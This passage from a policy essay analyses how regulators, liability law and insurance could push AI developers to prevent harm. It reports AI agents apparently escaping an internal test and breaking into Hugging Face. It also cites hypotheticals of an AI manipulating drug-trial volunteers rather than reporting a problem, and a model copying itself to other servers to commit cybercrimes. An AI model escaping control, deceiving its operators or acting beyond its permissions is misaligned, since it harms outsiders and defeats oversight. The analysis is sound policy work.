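It first used them on 29 August, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information, according to Mondaq. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, external evaluations and how the developers monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

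In October, Virkkunen said publicly that the EU AI Office had sent information requests about the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins. The office sent them because it judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Her description closely matches the August requests, so it isn't clear how much of this was new, although Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission contacted both companies in October about the incidents.

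On 6 November, the Commission asked more specifically how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents had been doing, ECO reports.

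If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. The Commission can then require the company to correct the problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can also fine the company, according to Mondaq. The formal request for answers already puts some pressure on the company, because failing to comply with it carries the same maximum fine as the violation.

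In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though unnamed sources said the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies to their requests. Neither company had received a fine over the incidents.

The Hugging Face attack is now public, so the first stage of *q* is complete for that case. Proving a violation could be harder. The AI Act exempts some research activities, and the agents escaped during an internal test. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI might also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for something that happened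 before 2 August, although the underlying duties had applied since 2025.

The Commission's decision on whether to pursue the case to a fine is partly political. Soares reports that after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Commissioners who expect retaliation against European exports might settle for a promise of better safeguards. If they think there is a 70% chance of proving a violation, a 50% chance of pursuing it to a fine and an 80% chance of winning the appeal, the developer has only a 28% chance of paying, even though the incident was front-page news.

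### The American inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

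The FTC probably asked for marketing material because it has no specific rule on how to contain AI agents and would instead have to show, for example, that a company misled customers about safety or harmed them unfairly. It also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the conduct breaks a specific rule or an earlier order. The investigation may therefore do more to uncover evidence than to punish past conduct.

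The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that logs showed the systems had been following instructions, not acting on their own, Infobae reports. If he is right, the companies will find it harder to blame unpredictable systems. Federal agencies make a similar distinction in voluntary guidance they published on 16 October. The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Damage that an agent causes by following its operator's instructions would fall outside that definition, so regulators need other rules for such cases.

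METR, which had investigated incidents for both companies, is also part of the FTC's inquiry. Its records could help the FTC prove a case. But if developers expect regulators to get outside investigators' records, they may give those investigators less access, especially where they aren't required to give any.

Infobae reported that the FTC had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November, and none seems to have become public by early December. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. Even if the FTC never wins a case, the company has to spend money on lawyers and executives' time on the inquiry, though this is a small burden for a company of its size.

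The White House has been less clear about consequences. On 9 October its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had recently created, responded to Anthropic's disclosures by saying that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the damage. It said that reporting was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate delay. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement named no penalty or enforcement mechanism, so *F* in the expression for a developer's payoff was undefined. Companies might still comply because they want government contracts or fear what an angry administration could do, but that kind of threat is hard to predict and may depend on which companies the administration favours.

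The group put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). CNA reports that he was still working on national reporting standards when the group met on 12 November.

### When looking for problems becomes expensive

A duty to report can punish the developers that look hardest for problems, because a company that barely monitors its agents may have nothing to report. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents and now face inquiries in Europe and North America, though Virkkunen said other companies had incidents too.

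Suppose two developers each have 20 similar incidents in a year, each incident carries a $10 million fine, and outsiders would discover 15% of them without the developer's help. The first developer monitors its agents closely, finds all 20 incidents and reports them, so it pays $200 million. The second is careless, finds none and pays $30 million for the three that outsiders discover. It also looks safer in the official statistics, which show three incidents for it and 20 for the first developer.

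Leniency for self-reporting can reverse this. If the fine for a reported incident were $1 million, the first developer would pay $20 million and the second would still pay $30 million. Close monitoring would then be worthwhile if it cost less than $10 million a year. If the reduced fine were $1.5 million instead, both developers would pay $30 million, and monitoring would again only add to expenses.

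The discount for reporting an incident has to depend on how likely outsiders are to find it. If the full fine is $10 million and outsiders would find 15% of incidents, a company that hides one faces an expected fine of $1.5 million, so the reduced fine has to be lower than that. If outsiders would find only 1%, the reduced fine would have to be below $100,000. Leniency therefore works best alongside independent detection by whistleblowers, victims and inspectors.

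Heavier penalties for concealment also encourage reporting. If hiding an incident tripled the fine to $30 million, the expected cost of hiding it would rise to $4.5 million, and a company would report even if it had to pay $4 million for doing so. But the higher fine would not apply to the second developer, which has hidden nothing because it never looked for incidents. If each reported incident brought a $4 million fine, the first developer would pay $80 million and the second still only $30 million. Penalties for concealment have to come with a duty to monitor agents and keep logs, and a fine for neglecting that duty, because otherwise they mainly give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

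GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and piloting safe harbours, which would spare companies some penalties if they report early and candidly. The safe harbours would also require companies to plan how to fix the failure, and officials would check that they did. Without that condition, a company that could pay $1 million per report might keep paying the reduced fine and change nothing. A regulator could also refuse leniency for deliberate violations, repeated failures, or reports made only after a journalist has asked about the failure. Victims could still sue the company, possibly using its own report as evidence, so a safe harbour from fines removes only part of the risk of reporting.

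The Super Intelligence Force moved towards leniency at its November meeting, but news outlets differed on who would benefit. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies hit by AI-driven attacks that overwhelmed their defences. On Geller's account, the policy would protect a company in Hugging Face's position but not one in OpenAI's. It could still help regulators notice developers' failures, because victims would have less to fear from reporting an attack.

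On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. It emphasises ongoing monitoring, independent testing and limits on what systems may do without approval, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges and how to settle a case. If they give real credit for monitoring, a developer that looks for problems would have some protection when it finds one. The guidance creates no new offence, though, and it helps a developer only where prosecutors could already have brought a case.

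## Liability for harm

Officials must choose to pursue a fine, but anyone injured by a model can sue its developer without a regulator's help. These suits fall under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs other than broken contracts. American judges have built most of tort law case by case, so it covers AI developers even where no legislature has mentioned them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to them now. Strict liability for AI development in general would require a new statute or an unusually bold court.

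### The four steps of a claim

The injured person (the plaintiff) has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused their injury, and that courts award money for that kind of loss.

A company owes reasonable care to everyone whose body or property it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who never bought anything from it, but this duty mostly doesn't cover other kinds of harm. In Ramakrishnan's reading, if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot has sexual conversations with a child and causes severe distress but no physical injury, the victim has no negligence claim against the developer under existing law. He wants judges to fill this gap by borrowing from criminal law and related fields, so that developers would have to take care not to release agents that do things a person could not lawfully do.

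Duty is also harder to establish when a criminal misused the model. Developers are usually not liable for misuse they could not have foreseen, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that hacking is hard to call unforeseeable when many developers acknowledge the danger themselves. Judges may still refuse to hear the case. Some have protected gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable shootings because they thought such liability would be bad for society or too hard to administer, and courts in different states could similarly disagree about AI.

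Breach means taking less care than a reasonable company would have. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release a model ahead of Google. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. To prove breach, the plaintiff's lawyers need internal documents and expert witnesses, but many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer breach from a model's behaviour alone when that behaviour is as plainly wrong as encouraging a suicide.

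The plaintiff then has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Suppose a company skips a test that had a 40% chance of exposing the flaw that injured someone. Courts normally require proof that the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury, so the company could admit it was careless and still pay nothing. At 60%, it would pay for the whole injury. Weil argues that AI models are so opaque that plaintiffs will often fail to prove causation. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have repeatedly relaxed the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

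If the plaintiff proves all this, the developer pays for medical bills, lost wages, damaged property and suffering. Most viable claims settle before then. The judge had refused to dismiss *Garcia*, a suit brought by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases. A settlement compensates the family, but other developers don't learn from it how much care a court would have required. Some plaintiffs want a court order instead of money, as in public nuisance suits to stop an activity altogether.

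### How much care is enough

American judges often explain reasonable care with a test from a 1947 decision about a barge that had broken loose and sunk in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of preventing the accident with its probability multiplied by the harm. In the modern version, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent:

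**B < Δh × H**

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, Δ*h* is how much it lowers the chance of harm, and *H* is the full harm. Suppose a $10 million precaution cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 5% to 2%. It prevents $15 million of expected harm, so omitting it is negligent. A second $10 million precaution that cut the chance from 2% to 1% would prevent only $5 million, so a company could reasonably omit it.

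The table shows how the first precaution changes the company's expected costs under each rule, assuming victims always sue and courts make no mistakes.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Omit the precaution | $25 million in damages | $25 million in damages |
| Take the precaution | $10 million for the precaution | $20 million (the precaution, plus $10 million in damages) |

The company would take the precaution under either rule. But suppose it also knows of an unusual safety technique that costs $4 million and would cut the remaining risk from 2% to 1%, reducing expected harm by $5 million. No competitor uses the technique, so a court may never learn that it exists. The company would save nothing by adopting it under a negligence rule, but under strict liability its expected costs would fall from $20 million to $19 million. Weil has this kind of case in mind when he writes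 that strict liability can produce the best precautions rather than reasonable ones.

The choice of rule can also change whether a company builds a model at all. If a model would earn $15 million before these costs, a careful company that builds it makes $5 million under negligence but loses $5 million under strict liability.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instructions, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Nobody can say with confidence that a given technique lowers the chance of a catastrophe by three percentage points, and jurors can more easily check whether a company did what its competitors do. Negligence liability therefore gives developers only a weak incentive to invent new safety techniques, although a court can find an entire industry careless, as Hand did in a 1932 case about tugboats without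 radios.

### When everyone was careful

People who blast with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the harm that results, however careful they were, because judges regard these activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should also treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands as abnormally dangerous.

Existing doctrine makes this difficult. Courts have generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them, and an influential summary of American tort law excludes any activity in common use. As more companies build models with dangerous abilities, developers will find it easier to argue that their work is not unusual. Product liability law is stricter than ordinary negligence in some respects, and the judge in *Garcia* applied it to a chatbot. But it covers only products that a company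 sells or distributes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a suit over that attack would probably have to rest on negligence.

A legislature could change the rule directly. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, addresses a case in which a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The victims would only have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. The developer would then be liable regardless of the precautions it had taken.

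Weil's main argument for strict liability is that courts in negligence cases rarely consider whether a developer should have built a system in the first place. Ramakrishnan thinks Weil exaggerates. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, and Ramakrishnan sees no reason to treat the release of a dangerous model differently. A developer that told jurors it had no way to predict or prevent the model's behaviour would only invite punitive damages for releasing it anyway. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defence.

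He is probably right about flagrant cases. A jury would be much less likely to find negligence in a marginal case, such as the carefully built model in the first section that earned $0.5 billion and carried $0.8 billion in expected damages. To do so, jurors would need fairly precise estimates of both the model's benefits and a 0.4% risk. Negligence liability may therefore deter some reckless releases but have little effect on how many models companies build or how quickly they build them.

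Ramakrishnan's stronger objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does while it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot provides society with $300 million in benefits a year and causes $80 million in expected harm despite proper care. The developer keeps $50 million of the benefits. Society gains a net $220 million, but a strictly liable developer loses $30 million and withdraws the chatbot. The developer could instead keep offering it but train it to refuse ordinary questions about medicine doses.

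Weil would subsidise beneficial development separately. He also argues that customers will pay higher prices for products they value, and that liability slows a company only when the expected harm approaches the benefits. The chatbot in the example would be viable if hospitals paid another $30 million for it, but higher prices would not help much when the benefits go to people who aren't customers. Ramakrishnan doubts that a subsidy could solve that problem, because officials would have to reward particular answers to particular users. A general grant would leave the developer with the same reason to make its model refuse.

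### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Neither rule deals with the largest risks. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters for which nobody could collect compensation. A developer cannot pay damages beyond its assets, and nobody would be left to sue over human extinction. Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay for such risks earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been much worse.

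Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and has trouble finding volunteers. Instead of reporting the problem, it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The victims can sue, and the company can pay them compensation. But the same tendency to deceive might have led a more capable system to wait for a chance to escape human control. Weil would have the court also award punitive damages for that larger risk.

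The following figures are invented. A developer releases a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm that nobody could compensate is $1 billion. The model also has a one in ten chance of causing a lesser accident, and the same precaution would prevent both. The punitive damages for the lesser accident should then be

**$1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion**

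Before the release, the developer faces a 10% chance of paying $10 billion, an expected cost of $1 billion. It would therefore be willing to spend up to $1 billion on the precaution, plus whatever the precaution saved it in ordinary damages. If victims won only half of their cases, the award would have to be $20 billion to keep the expected cost the same.

The calculation depends on lesser accidents being reasonably common. If the chance of one is 1%, the award rises to $100 billion, and at 0.1% it rises to $1 trillion, which no developer could be sure of paying. Weil writes that with 1,000 lesser accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the most a company could insure, but he concedes that with only ten they probably wouldn't change developers' behaviour towards the most extreme risks.

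In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, Weil estimates that insurance policies currently cover up to about $10 billion, though he thinks the limit could be higher. At $10 billion per accident, payouts from 1,000 lesser accidents would cover the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe, equivalent to a million deaths at the $10 million per death that American regulators use. Payouts from ten would cover 10,000 deaths. An AI system that behaved well until it could do something irreversible might cause no lesser accidents. If such systems seem likely, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release, as the United States does for medicines.

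Developers might also learn to prevent lesser accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and proposes that courts setting punitive damages give heavy weight to how closely the accident is connected to the catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 10% chance each of leaking private data and of deceiving its operators, and only precautions against deception would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If courts added $5 billion in punitive damages to both kinds of case, a developer could save $500 million in expected damages by fixing the leaks alone. If they put the whole $10 billion on deception, fixing the leaks would save it no punitive damages. This works only if the court knows which accidents resemble the catastrophe, and experts disagree about that.

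Courts would also have to estimate the expected harm from a disaster that never happened. In the interview Weil considers a system that could kill a million people, with a probability of 0.01%, or cause human extinction, with a probability of one in a million. Counting only people alive today, the first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $10 million per death, the total is $81 billion. If a defence expert persuaded the jury that the chance of extinction was one in 100 million, the total would fall to $1.8 billion.

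Weil expects each side to call experts, and notes that the accident itself gives some evidence about what the developer should have known. He argues that juries need not be accurate in each case as long as they don't err consistently in one direction, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average. That is a reasonable defence against random error, but nobody could tell whether juries were consistently wrong about extinction, since there are no past cases to check them against.

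American constitutional law may be the hardest obstacle to awarding punitive damages for near-disasters. Judges generally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a careful developer whose model came close to disaster would not owe them. A legislature could remove that requirement, but not the constitutional due process limits on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would survive.

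The break-in at Hugging Face resembles the near misses that Weil describes. If repairing the damage cost the company $5 million (another invented figure), a nine-to-one limit would cap punitive damages at $45 million. A lesser accident would have to cause more than $1.1 billion in compensable harm before a court could add $10 billion in punitive damages.

The Supreme Court has sometimes been more flexible. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. Weil's proposal goes much further, because most of the people at risk would not be parties to the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case. The Court would have to extend or distinguish these decisions to allow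 awards as large as the proposal requires.

### Reasons not to look for danger

If a developer tests its model for a danger, finds it and releases the model anyway, plaintiffs can use the results to show that the model could cause the harm and that the company knew. Proof that the company knew can expose it to punitive damages. According to Ramakrishnan, makers of toxic substances have long had the same reason to avoid testing their products, but regulators can require manufacturers of chemicals and cars to test and disclose the results. American regulators have much less power over AI developers.

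Test records can also help the company. In the Raine case, OpenAI relies on its testing to argue that it took reasonable care, and a jury could treat a failure to test as negligence in itself. A developer's gain from testing for a danger therefore depends on what it expects to find and whether it is willing to fix the problem. It has the strongest incentive not to test when it suspects a serious problem that would be expensive to fix.

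Strict liability would only partly solve this. Plaintiffs would no longer need evidence of what the company knew to establish liability, but that evidence could still affect damages, because jurors tend to award more for suffering when they think a company behaved badly. Plaintiffs would also still have to prove that the company's model caused the harm.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that can either run a model on its own servers, where it can log what users do, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Victims might be able to trace 80% of attacks made with the hosted model, but only 10% of those made with the downloaded version. A strictly liable developer would then pay eight times as much for the same amount of harm if it hosted the model, even though a hosted model is easier to control. Under negligence, a jury might find it careless to publish the weights, which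 gives the developer some reason not to do so.

The punitive damages Weil proposes could make the problem worse. A company that discovered its model had nearly caused a disaster would have evidence for a $10 billion award against it. Its lawyers would probably advise it to investigate as little as possible, unless another rule made that more expensive than investigating.

Ramakrishnan suggests several such rules. Legislatures could order developers to pay extra damages if they failed to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or if they hadn't hired competent independent investigators. Legislatures could also make executives and directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not used outside investigators. And they could penalise a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable company used, if the precaution might have prevented the disaster. That would make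 it riskier to ignore a competitor's new safety technique.

He doubts these rules would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing, and that officials or independent experts need the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. His account of the incentive is persuasive, but it rests mainly on reasoning and experience with other products. Nobody has measured how many tests AI developers have avoided for fear of lawsuits.

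### Whether liability adds anything

Developers have reasons to prevent harm even if nobody can sue them. Customers leave after a scandal, governments cancel contracts, and executives would die in the worst disasters along with everyone else. On this view, liability mostly adds legal costs and gives developers little further reason to prevent harm.

The objection is strongest for harm to a developer's own customers, who can switch to a competitor or demand compensation. Weil replies that people who aren't customers have no such power. If an agent built for one company shuts down another company's computers, the victims have no subscription with the developer to cancel. Without liability, the developer and its customers keep the benefits of the agent while other people bear much of the risk.

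Executives' fear of death doesn't close the gap either. As the first section noted, it doesn't account for everyone else's losses, and it gives executives no reason to prevent disasters they would survive. For harms larger than those in an ordinary lawsuit but short of the end of civilisation, such as an attack that shuts down a city's hospitals, the threat of damages could add a great deal to what a developer already stands to lose.

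Liability may be less useful for slowing development. Weil argues that fears of lost innovation are overstated, because AI is valuable enough for companies to keep investing in it even after paying for its risks. By the same reasoning, companies that expect enormous profits would continue building powerful models under strict liability, just as expected damages did not stop the project in the first section's example.

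Lawsuits can also harm a company beyond the damages it pays. Plaintiffs can force it to hand over internal messages, which may embarrass it or prompt an investigation. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money does. Evidence from other industries gives a better idea of how large these effects are.

### Protection in exchange for certification

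In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes offering AI developers protection from some liability if they meet safety standards. Governments would authorise private organisations to set the standards and certify the developers that meet them. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models.

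Ball's arrangement could persuade a developer to adopt standards that the threat of damages alone would not. Suppose misuse of the developer's models causes $300 million in expected harm and victims recover half of it, so the developer expects to pay $150 million. Adopting the standards would cost $100 million and cut the expected harm to $120 million. Under liability alone, this would reduce the developer's expected damages by only $90 million, which is less than the standards cost. Under Ball's arrangement, the developer would avoid the whole $150 million and come out $50 million ahead by adopting them.

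Certification could also ease the problem Ramakrishnan describes, since a protected developer could let the certifier examine its failures with less fear of creating evidence for plaintiffs. The extra damages Ramakrishnan discusses for companies that fail to hire independent investigators would also encourage outside examination, but through a penalty instead of a reward.

The clearest drawback is that victims could no longer recover damages from the developer, and the criminal who misused the model might have no money. Private certifiers might also compete for clients by offering lenient standards. Ball proposes government oversight to prevent this. The proposal would be more convincing if developers lost their liability protection when their certifier lost its authorisation, because they would then have a reason to avoid the most lenient certifier.

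Weil's criticism of negligence applies here too. Accepted safety practices may not be good enough for systems that nobody fully understands, and a protected developer has little financial reason to exceed them. In the example, suppose another precaution, costing $20 million, would prevent $50 million of harm from misuse. An uncertified developer would take it because it would save $25 million in damages, but a certified developer would save nothing by doing so.

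Even so, society would be better off with certification in this case. The standards and the remaining harm would cost $220 million in total, compared with $270 million if the developer stayed out and took only the smaller precaution. But if weak standards cut the harm only to $200 million, the total with certification would be $300 million. The developer would still join, because the protection would be worth just as much to it.

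## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages it might owe. Even a rich company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that because a company can lose no more than its assets, it decides how careful to be as if any harm greater than its assets were equal to them.

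Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and its models carry a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance. Its yearly value is

**to society: 0.05% × $1 trillion = $500 million**

**to the developer: 0.05% × $50 billion = $25 million**

The developer skips the precaution because the benefit to the developer is only an eighth of the cost, even though the benefit to society is two and a half times the cost. Under strict liability, the developer would need at least $400 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

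A negligence rule does somewhat better, as Shavell showed. If courts regard the precaution as part of reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing, while one that omits it faces the full 0.1% chance of losing everything. A developer with $200 billion in assets would then take the precaution, but one with $50 billion would still skip it, because its expected loss from doing so is only $50 million.

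Limited assets also affect which precautions a company prefers. Suppose the $200 million paid for an emergency shutdown system that cut the harm from an accident from $1 trillion to $500 billion without making an accident less likely. Society would again gain $500 million a year. The developer would gain nothing, because an accident would still take its whole $50 billion.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an effect in the opposite direction, first identified by the economist Randolph Beard. If a company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims, so precautions effectively cost it slightly less. In this example the discount is about $100,000 on a $200 million precaution, so the effect hardly matters for rare disasters.

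### How much a developer has to lose

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the filing quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company expected another $84.6 billion from its share offering and a private placement, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If *W* were the sum of these, about $216 billion, the precaution would be worth $108 million to Anthropic, which is still less than the precaution costs.

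But shareholders can lose the company's whole market value, not just its cash, which gives a highly valued developer much more reason to be careful. A disaster that bankrupted Anthropic would wipe out its market value of about $2 trillion, even if victims recovered only a fraction of that. A precaution that halved a 0.1% chance of that outcome would be worth $1 billion to the shareholders, so they should want the company to take it.

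Even when a developer is liable, its owners can ignore any harm beyond the company's value. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Halving a 0.1% chance of a disaster on that scale would be worth $8 billion to society and at most $1 billion to Anthropic's shareholders. The gap is wider for a developer that is running out of money, since its owners have little left to lose and might welcome a gamble. A large company could also limit its losses by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, although courts sometimes hold the parent company responsible.

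Victims might have to share what remains with suppliers. Observer reports that Anthropic's filing of 10 November disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which $70.7 billion falls due by September 2027. If suppliers claimed the full amount and ranked equally with victims owed $1 trillion, the victims would receive about $114 billion of the $216 billion, or 11 cents on the dollar. Suppliers could rent much of the computing power to someone else, so their claims would probably be smaller.

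### Compulsory insurance

Requiring a developer to buy insurance could make it face the whole risk. In the example, an insurer that covered the full $1 trillion and priced the risk exactly would charge $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. The developer would then spend $200 million on the precaution to save $500 million in premiums. Trout thinks the law would have to require this policy, because a developer whose expected loss without insurance is only $50 million a year would never buy it voluntarily.

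Insurance can also make a company careless, which economists call moral hazard. For example, a developer might face a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss that it could pay for itself, and be able to halve that chance with a $20 million precaution. Without insurance, the precaution reduces the developer's expected damages by $50 million, so it is worth taking. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the precaution saves the developer nothing, so the developer skips it. The insurer can restore the incentive by charging careful customers less, if it can identify them. It can also make the developer pay the first $5 billion of any loss, so that the precaution saves the developer $25 million, more than it costs.

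Trout's model starts with the care that companies would take if markets and courts worked perfectly. Limited assets, competition, overconfidence, the hope of a government bailout and other factors can reduce that care. Insurance reduces it a little more through moral hazard, but insurers increase it when they inspect customers, adjust premiums, refuse bad risks or fund safety research. Buying insurance reduces harm overall only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, which is possible only where companies were taking too little care to begin with.

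Like liability, insurance adds little to safety when a product harms the company's own customers, and adds most when a rare catastrophe harms outsiders. Trout's example of such a catastrophe is a model under test that copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Insurers may also pay for safety research that no single company would fund because its rivals would copy the results. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes, something millions of individual drivers could hardly have organised.

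Trout recommends a narrow insurance mandate for a few major developers, covering only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would all buy from one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. With one insurer, developers could not shop around for the most lenient inspector, and the mutual would keep the benefit of any research it funded. Its members would pay for one another's disasters, so each would want strict standards for the rest. The mandate would bar developers from using a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the risk would stay with the developer.

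Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. He states in the paper that the company did not fund the research. An insurance mandate would enlarge the AI insurance market, though a single mutual insurer might shut the company out of it.

The mandate's effect on prices depends on how much insurance is available. Weil estimates that a policy can currently cover up to $10 billion. Adding that to the developer's $50 billion in assets would raise the private value of the $200 million precaution from $25 million to $30 million. The cover would have to reach $350 billion to make the precaution worthwhile for the developer.

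An insurer could instead refuse to cover any developer that omits the precaution, and if insurance were mandatory, that refusal would amount to a ban. But an insurer that could lose at most $10 billion gains only $5 million a year from the precaution, so it has little reason to insist on a $200 million expense. The insurer can ignore harm above its policy limit, just as the developer ignores harm it can't pay for. A legislature could solve this by writing safety conditions into the mandate, but it would then be regulating developers directly, with insurers as its inspectors.

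### Lessons from cyber insurance

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are sceptical of relying on liability and insurance to make AI safe. Their paper *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) draws on the history of cybersecurity, where companies have for years faced lawsuits over data breaches and bought insurance against them without becoming reliably secure.

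Insurers need to learn which precautions work, and the threat of lawsuits makes this harder. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) found that breached companies commonly put lawyers in charge of the investigation. To keep the findings out of court, the lawyers often discouraged written reports and limited who could see the results. Both the company and its insurer therefore learned less about how to prevent the next breach. An AI developer investigating an escaped agent would have the same reason for secrecy.

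Critics of the idea, whose examples Trout collects, have also found insurers that underpriced risks to win market share and encouraged customers to complete checklists instead of reducing danger. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that cyber insurers had little history to work from in the 2010s and suffered massive losses. They responded by raising premiums, narrowing cover and using more data.

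Those insurers could correct their prices because breaches happen often, but an insurer of AI catastrophes might see none for decades and then one that bankrupts it. Trout's mutual would remove the competition for market share, and a specialist with five customers could inspect each of them far more closely than a cyber insurer with thousands. The record is therefore strongest as evidence against a broad mandate served by many competing insurers, which Trout also considers the worse option. It still gives serious reason to worry about secrecy, because a mutual's members would be rivals who fear lawsuits. Trout favours no-fault liability partly because it leaves less to litigate. Requiring developers to share incident reports with the insurer, and keeping those reports out of lawsuits, might do more to reduce secrecy.

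### What insurers sell to AI developers

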